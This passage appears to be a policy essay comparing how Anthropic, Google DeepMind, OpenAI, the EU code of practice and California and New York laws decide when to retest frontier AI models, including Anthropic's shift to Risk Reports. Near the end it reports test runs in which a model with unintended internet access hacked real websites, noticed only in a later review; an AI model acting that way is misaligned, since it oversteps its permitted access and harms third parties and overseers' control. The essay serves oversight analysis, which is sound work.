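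A measured trigger has weaknesses that a date doesn't. A sudden improvement in one area, such as virology, might hardly affect a single number that averages capability across many areas. Performance can vary between areas: in Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on software repair and worse on a test of geography from images. Automated tests also can't measure gains from a method that nobody tries on M. If the team reuses January's prompts every month, M will appear not to improve. And the developer chooses the tests, the methods and the cut-off, so an outsider again has to trust its judgement.

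Constant testing would leave the shortest gaps between tests. Anthropic came fairly close to this during the development of Claude Opus 4, when it tested several snapshots of the model saved at different points in training. But serious tests often need finetuning and expert attention. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that a partly trained model may perform below its eventual level because it hasn't yet gone through some of its finetuning. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms, and a team that gets used to them may ignore a real one. If a weekly test wrongly signals danger 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 26 weeks is 1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 74%.

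The most sensible arrangement is probably a monthly automated check with a calendar limit behind it, so that a full round starts when the check shows a clear gain or after six months, whichever comes first. Suppose the check reliably detects a post-training gain of 1.3x. In the worst case, M has gained slightly less than that at one check, improves for another month before the next, and stays in use during a month of testing. With the other assumptions unchanged, the required margin is

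4 × 1.3 × g^(2/12)

or about 6.2x when g = 3 and 7.0x when g = 6, compared with 7.6x and 11.4x for the six-month clock alone. The advantage is greatest when progress is fast, which is also when the clock is least reliable. If the check misses a gain, the developer is back to relying on the clock, so it should keep the wider margin until it has shown that the check works. It would also have to assign someone to try each promising new method on models that the company has already released.

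## What replaced the rule, and how do other developers and laws decide when to test again?

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its deadline for testing models with a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Its policy no longer requires it to retest a model when people find better ways to use it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also had numerical triggers for testing, but both dropped the numbers in 2025. The closest rule to Anthropic's old one is now in the EU's code, which lists further post-training as a reason to assess an existing model again.

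### A deadline for publishing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the new schedule, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, refined it. A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has deployed publicly. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use if their risks of misalignment (pursuing goals their developer didn't intend) or of automating research significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. It always covers internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

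Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so readers may be relying on seven-month-old information just before the next report appears. Anthropic added the coverage date in July because it wanted the reports to be more thorough than its system cards without having to work in last-minute changes. The second report was the first to have a coverage date, and it used the full 30 days. It came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) points out, so the report missed a model that customers were already using.

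Outsiders can check a publication date much more easily than they could check the old rule, because they couldn't see whether Anthropic had started a comprehensive assessment of an older model on time. The first Risk Report came out on February 24, so the second was due by August 24. Anthropic published it on August 14, and the next one is due by February 14, 2027.

The wider scope is another gain. Under the old policy, Anthropic wrote about a model's capabilities mostly when it released the model. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must also describe the safeguards, say how much risk remains with them in place, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must discuss any departures from the practices described in the last report too.

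### When an analysis can't wait for the next report

Anthropic also has to publish an analysis of a single model when it publicly releases one that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models do.

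Version 3.0 used a stricter comparison, between a new public model and the models in Anthropic's most recent Risk Report. Anthropic now compares the new model with every model it has publicly analysed, including those covered only in a system card.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "significantly" means 10 points on the test of 100 tasks, and the latest Risk Report covers model M, which scores 40. In April the developer releases a model that scores 47 and analyses its risks in a system card. In June it releases another that scores 54. Under version 3.0, the June model is compared with M and is 14 points higher, so an analysis is due. Under version 3.4, it is compared with the April model and is 7 points higher, so none is due. Repeated 7-point gains could therefore add up to a large increase without making an analysis due.

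I wouldn't make too much of this.

The April model did get a published analysis, and the next Risk Report has to cover the June model within months anyway. Anthropic also tends to do more than the minimum for new releases. Six weeks after the first Risk Report, it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic tested that model in May for weapons, automated research and misalignment, and concluded that it did not advance the capability frontier. A developer can hardly know that a new model isn't significantly more capable without testing it, so new models will keep getting tests, but nothing comparable prompts a developer to retest older models.

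### What the rewrite left out

Suppose Anthropic clears M in January, and in February somebody publishes a scaffold that raises its score from 40 to 52. Under the old rule, M would have been due for a full round of tests in July. Under version 3.4, the scaffold doesn't trigger an early analysis, because M is already public and Anthropic hasn't released anything. (If M were an internal model, a big enough jump could trigger one, since that condition depends on risk and not on a release.)

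M will appear in the next Risk Report, which has to include evaluations of every model it covers. But the policy doesn't require new evaluations, and Anthropic says it will probably analyse similar models together. Anthropic also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. A conscientious team would take that as a reason to try the February scaffold on M, but the team could still reuse the January results if it were short of time.

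The rewrite also removed the fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for testing, the standard of matching a realistic attacker, and the forecast of how a model would do in the next round of tests. In version 3.4, the word "elicitation" appears only in the changelog, which uses it to describe rules that Anthropic abandoned in 2024. The new policy calls for plans to keep monitoring the risks. This is a weaker requirement than a forecast because a plan makes no prediction that could prove wrong.

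Anthropic must now explain its reasoning more often and more fully, but it has more freedom over the testing behind that reasoning. This could be worthwhile if readers can tell from a report how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities. Otherwise, a report published on time may rest on old measurements.

### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's reply

In the announcement of the rewrite, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests and leading other developers to adopt similar frameworks. But the capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected.

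Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

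Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to meet the safeguard requirements for more dangerous models, and that governments were moving slowly. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

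None of this explains why Anthropic had to drop the six-month retest. Even if it can't stop the best state hackers, it can still test M with a new scaffold. The ambiguity of the tests is a more relevant reason, since a model that passes every quick test in January will pass them again in July, and repeating them would waste time. But that applies to the strongest models. If a weaker model that Anthropic keeps under lighter safeguards went from failing a quick test to passing it, the result would be very informative.

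Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, left the retest rule out of their list of what changed. They were most concerned that the new policy, unlike the old one, doesn't imply that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. They feared that this made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

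GovAI's overall view became more positive, however. It had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very burdensome requirements. GovAI also valued the reporting on internal models, since a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it. Its remaining objection, which bears directly on testing, is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

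This is also a fair criticism of the old rule, because Anthropic judged its own comprehensive assessments. But the old rule at least required a specific step for existing models. Under the new rule, even a strict external reviewer couldn't call a skipped retest a breach.

### Did the Risk Reports retest older models?

The February report mostly argues from the strongest model to the weaker ones. For automated research, Anthropic bases its case on the limits of Claude Opus 4.6 and sets the other models aside because they have weaker general capabilities. The argument has this form:

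old model with today's methods ≤ new model with today's methods < threshold

If both steps hold, nobody needs to retest the old model. A new scaffold may help it, but the same scaffold or a better one was available to the new model, which still fell short.

Showing that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold had become difficult. On one suite of research tasks it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought there was more than a 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the survey this weight because the model had reached the top of most of the autonomy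 tests.

The survey question keeps part of the old idea by asking what further elicitation could achieve. But it covers only the next three months, while a Risk Report may have to last six months. The respondents worked for Anthropic, and some had used earlier checkpoints instead of the final model.

The same report describes an early version of the kind of measure Anthropic lacked when it settled for a rule based on calendar time. Anthropic's staff estimate how much more raw computation the previous model would have needed to match the new one. The estimates suggested fairly steady progress over the past year, though Anthropic had low confidence in them. Because the measure compares a model with its successor, it can't replace a time-based rule for retesting an unchanged model.

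The argument from the strongest model doesn't hold for biological and chemical weapons, because Sonnet 4 has lighter safeguards than Opus 4.6. The report's summary doesn't mention retesting Sonnet 4 with 2026 methods.

By August, Anthropic's strongest model was "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower than Mythos Preview even though it is newer. That gap may be noise, but the first step of the argument, that older models are weaker, needs to be checked for each skill.

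The August report was more useful for disclosing problems with safeguards that even a perfect retest of M in July would not have found. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz points to 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet, three of which led to the hacking of real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review. The Next Web considers it more serious that the filters against bioweapon requests had been off for contractors' chats for eleven months.

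External checking is still mostly voluntary. Version 3.4 requires an outside review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research to a dramatic degree. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, but it didn't request one for the August report. Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, published an original and an updated version of its review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed.

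### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a rule much like Anthropic's. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of finetuning progress. It would set its warning scores low enough that a model couldn't reach a dangerous level before the next round. The rough formula used above for Anthropic's margin gives a required margin of 6 × 3^(4/12) ≈ 8.7x, assuming post-training gains of 3x a year and a month for testing. This is larger than Anthropic's margin because the shorter finetuning interval didn't fully offset the larger compute step.

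Google DeepMind dropped both numbers in February 2025. Its September 2025 framework describes regular testing of the most powerful models and of any model that shows an exceptional rise in capability. The company may test more often, or lower its warning scores, if progress is so fast that the margin no longer looks adequate. Linking the interval to the margin is sensible, but it gives outsiders no testing date to check.

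OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for testing before, during and after training, as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included testing at every doubling of effective compute and every major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework set no interval in months. OpenAI planned to test versions finetuned for a particular kind of misuse, so the tests accounted for post-training even though it wasn't a separate trigger.

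The April 2025 revision replaced the doubling with a list of occasions for testing. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, including important ones that only its staff use. It also tests an existing model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as the release of its weights or the option to finetune it. Smaller updates also require testing if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. This last condition is awkward to apply, because someone has to measure the increase to know that it was unexpected.

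OpenAI is unusually clear about elicitation. It treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, watches for new techniques outside the company, and reconsiders its approach as needed. If the February scaffold raised M's score from 40 to 52, OpenAI's staff would have a good reason to retest M, but no deadline for doing so.

### The European Union

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice have to run a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. The code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, test-time compute or the tools a model can use. A signatory's framework could, for example, require tests every six months or whenever test-time compute doubles.

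After release, a signatory must update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies the risks to the European Commission's AI Office, if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include better evaluation methods, new evidence that the earlier assessment was inaccurate, and a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, more tools or more test-time compute. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model in the EU.

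Either finetuning or a better scaffold can therefore be enough to require a new assessment. If M's developer must treat any score of 50 or more as dangerous, M's rise from 40 to 52 would probably count as a material change, while an equal rise from 5 to 17 in another model might not.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. This looks like Anthropic's old rule, but the developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception is a problem when the weights stay the same and only outsiders' methods improve, because a developer that hasn't tried the new methods may sincerely believe that nothing has changed.

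A company that finetunes another developer's model usually doesn't have these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it generally becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Finetuning usually takes far less, so usually only the original developer has a duty to notice what others have done with its model.

### California and New York

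California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment in that report. Finetuning alone can count as a substantial modification, but the developer decides which modifications are substantial and must explain in its framework how it decides. A scaffold that someone else publishes doesn't modify the model, so M would not need a new report.

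The law also requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This requirement doesn't clearly oblige them to make new assessments. GovAI considers the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what California and the EU expect.

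Unlike a voluntary policy, SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. A six-month retest in that framework would therefore be a legal duty. But Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so the schedule in its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't necessarily enforceable by the state.

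New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and it uses the same kind of trigger, the release of a new or substantially modified model. Under both laws, developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. That review could lead a company to change its testing methods, but neither law requires the company to rerun the tests on M.

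The table sets the rules side by side, with the date of each company's version, since the companies revise them often.

| Who sets the rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Fixed interval | Do post-training gains count? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4x effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Six months | Yes, measured by the calendar | Anthropic; yearly outside review of procedure |
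| Anthropic, July 2026 | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal one with significantly greater risks | Risk Report every three to six months | Only if Anthropic judges that they matter | Anthropic; the same yearly review; outside review of reports in some cases |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x effective compute, or three months of finetuning progress | Three months | Yes, for finetuning | The company |
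| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular testing, or an exceptional rise in capability | None stated | Only through the company's judgement | The company |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x effective compute, a major breakthrough, or any non-trivial change | None | Yes, if the change is non-trivial | The company |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, a significant change in use, or an unexpectedly large gain | None | Yes, if the gain is large enough | The company |
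| EU code of practice | Release, or a material change that undermines the earlier justification | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yes, by name | The AI Office; independent evaluators in many cases |
| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Three months for summaries of internal-use assessments, unless the developer sets another schedule | Yes, if the developer's own criteria call the change substantial | The state attorney general |
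| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Yearly review of the framework | Yes, if the change is substantial | State authorities |
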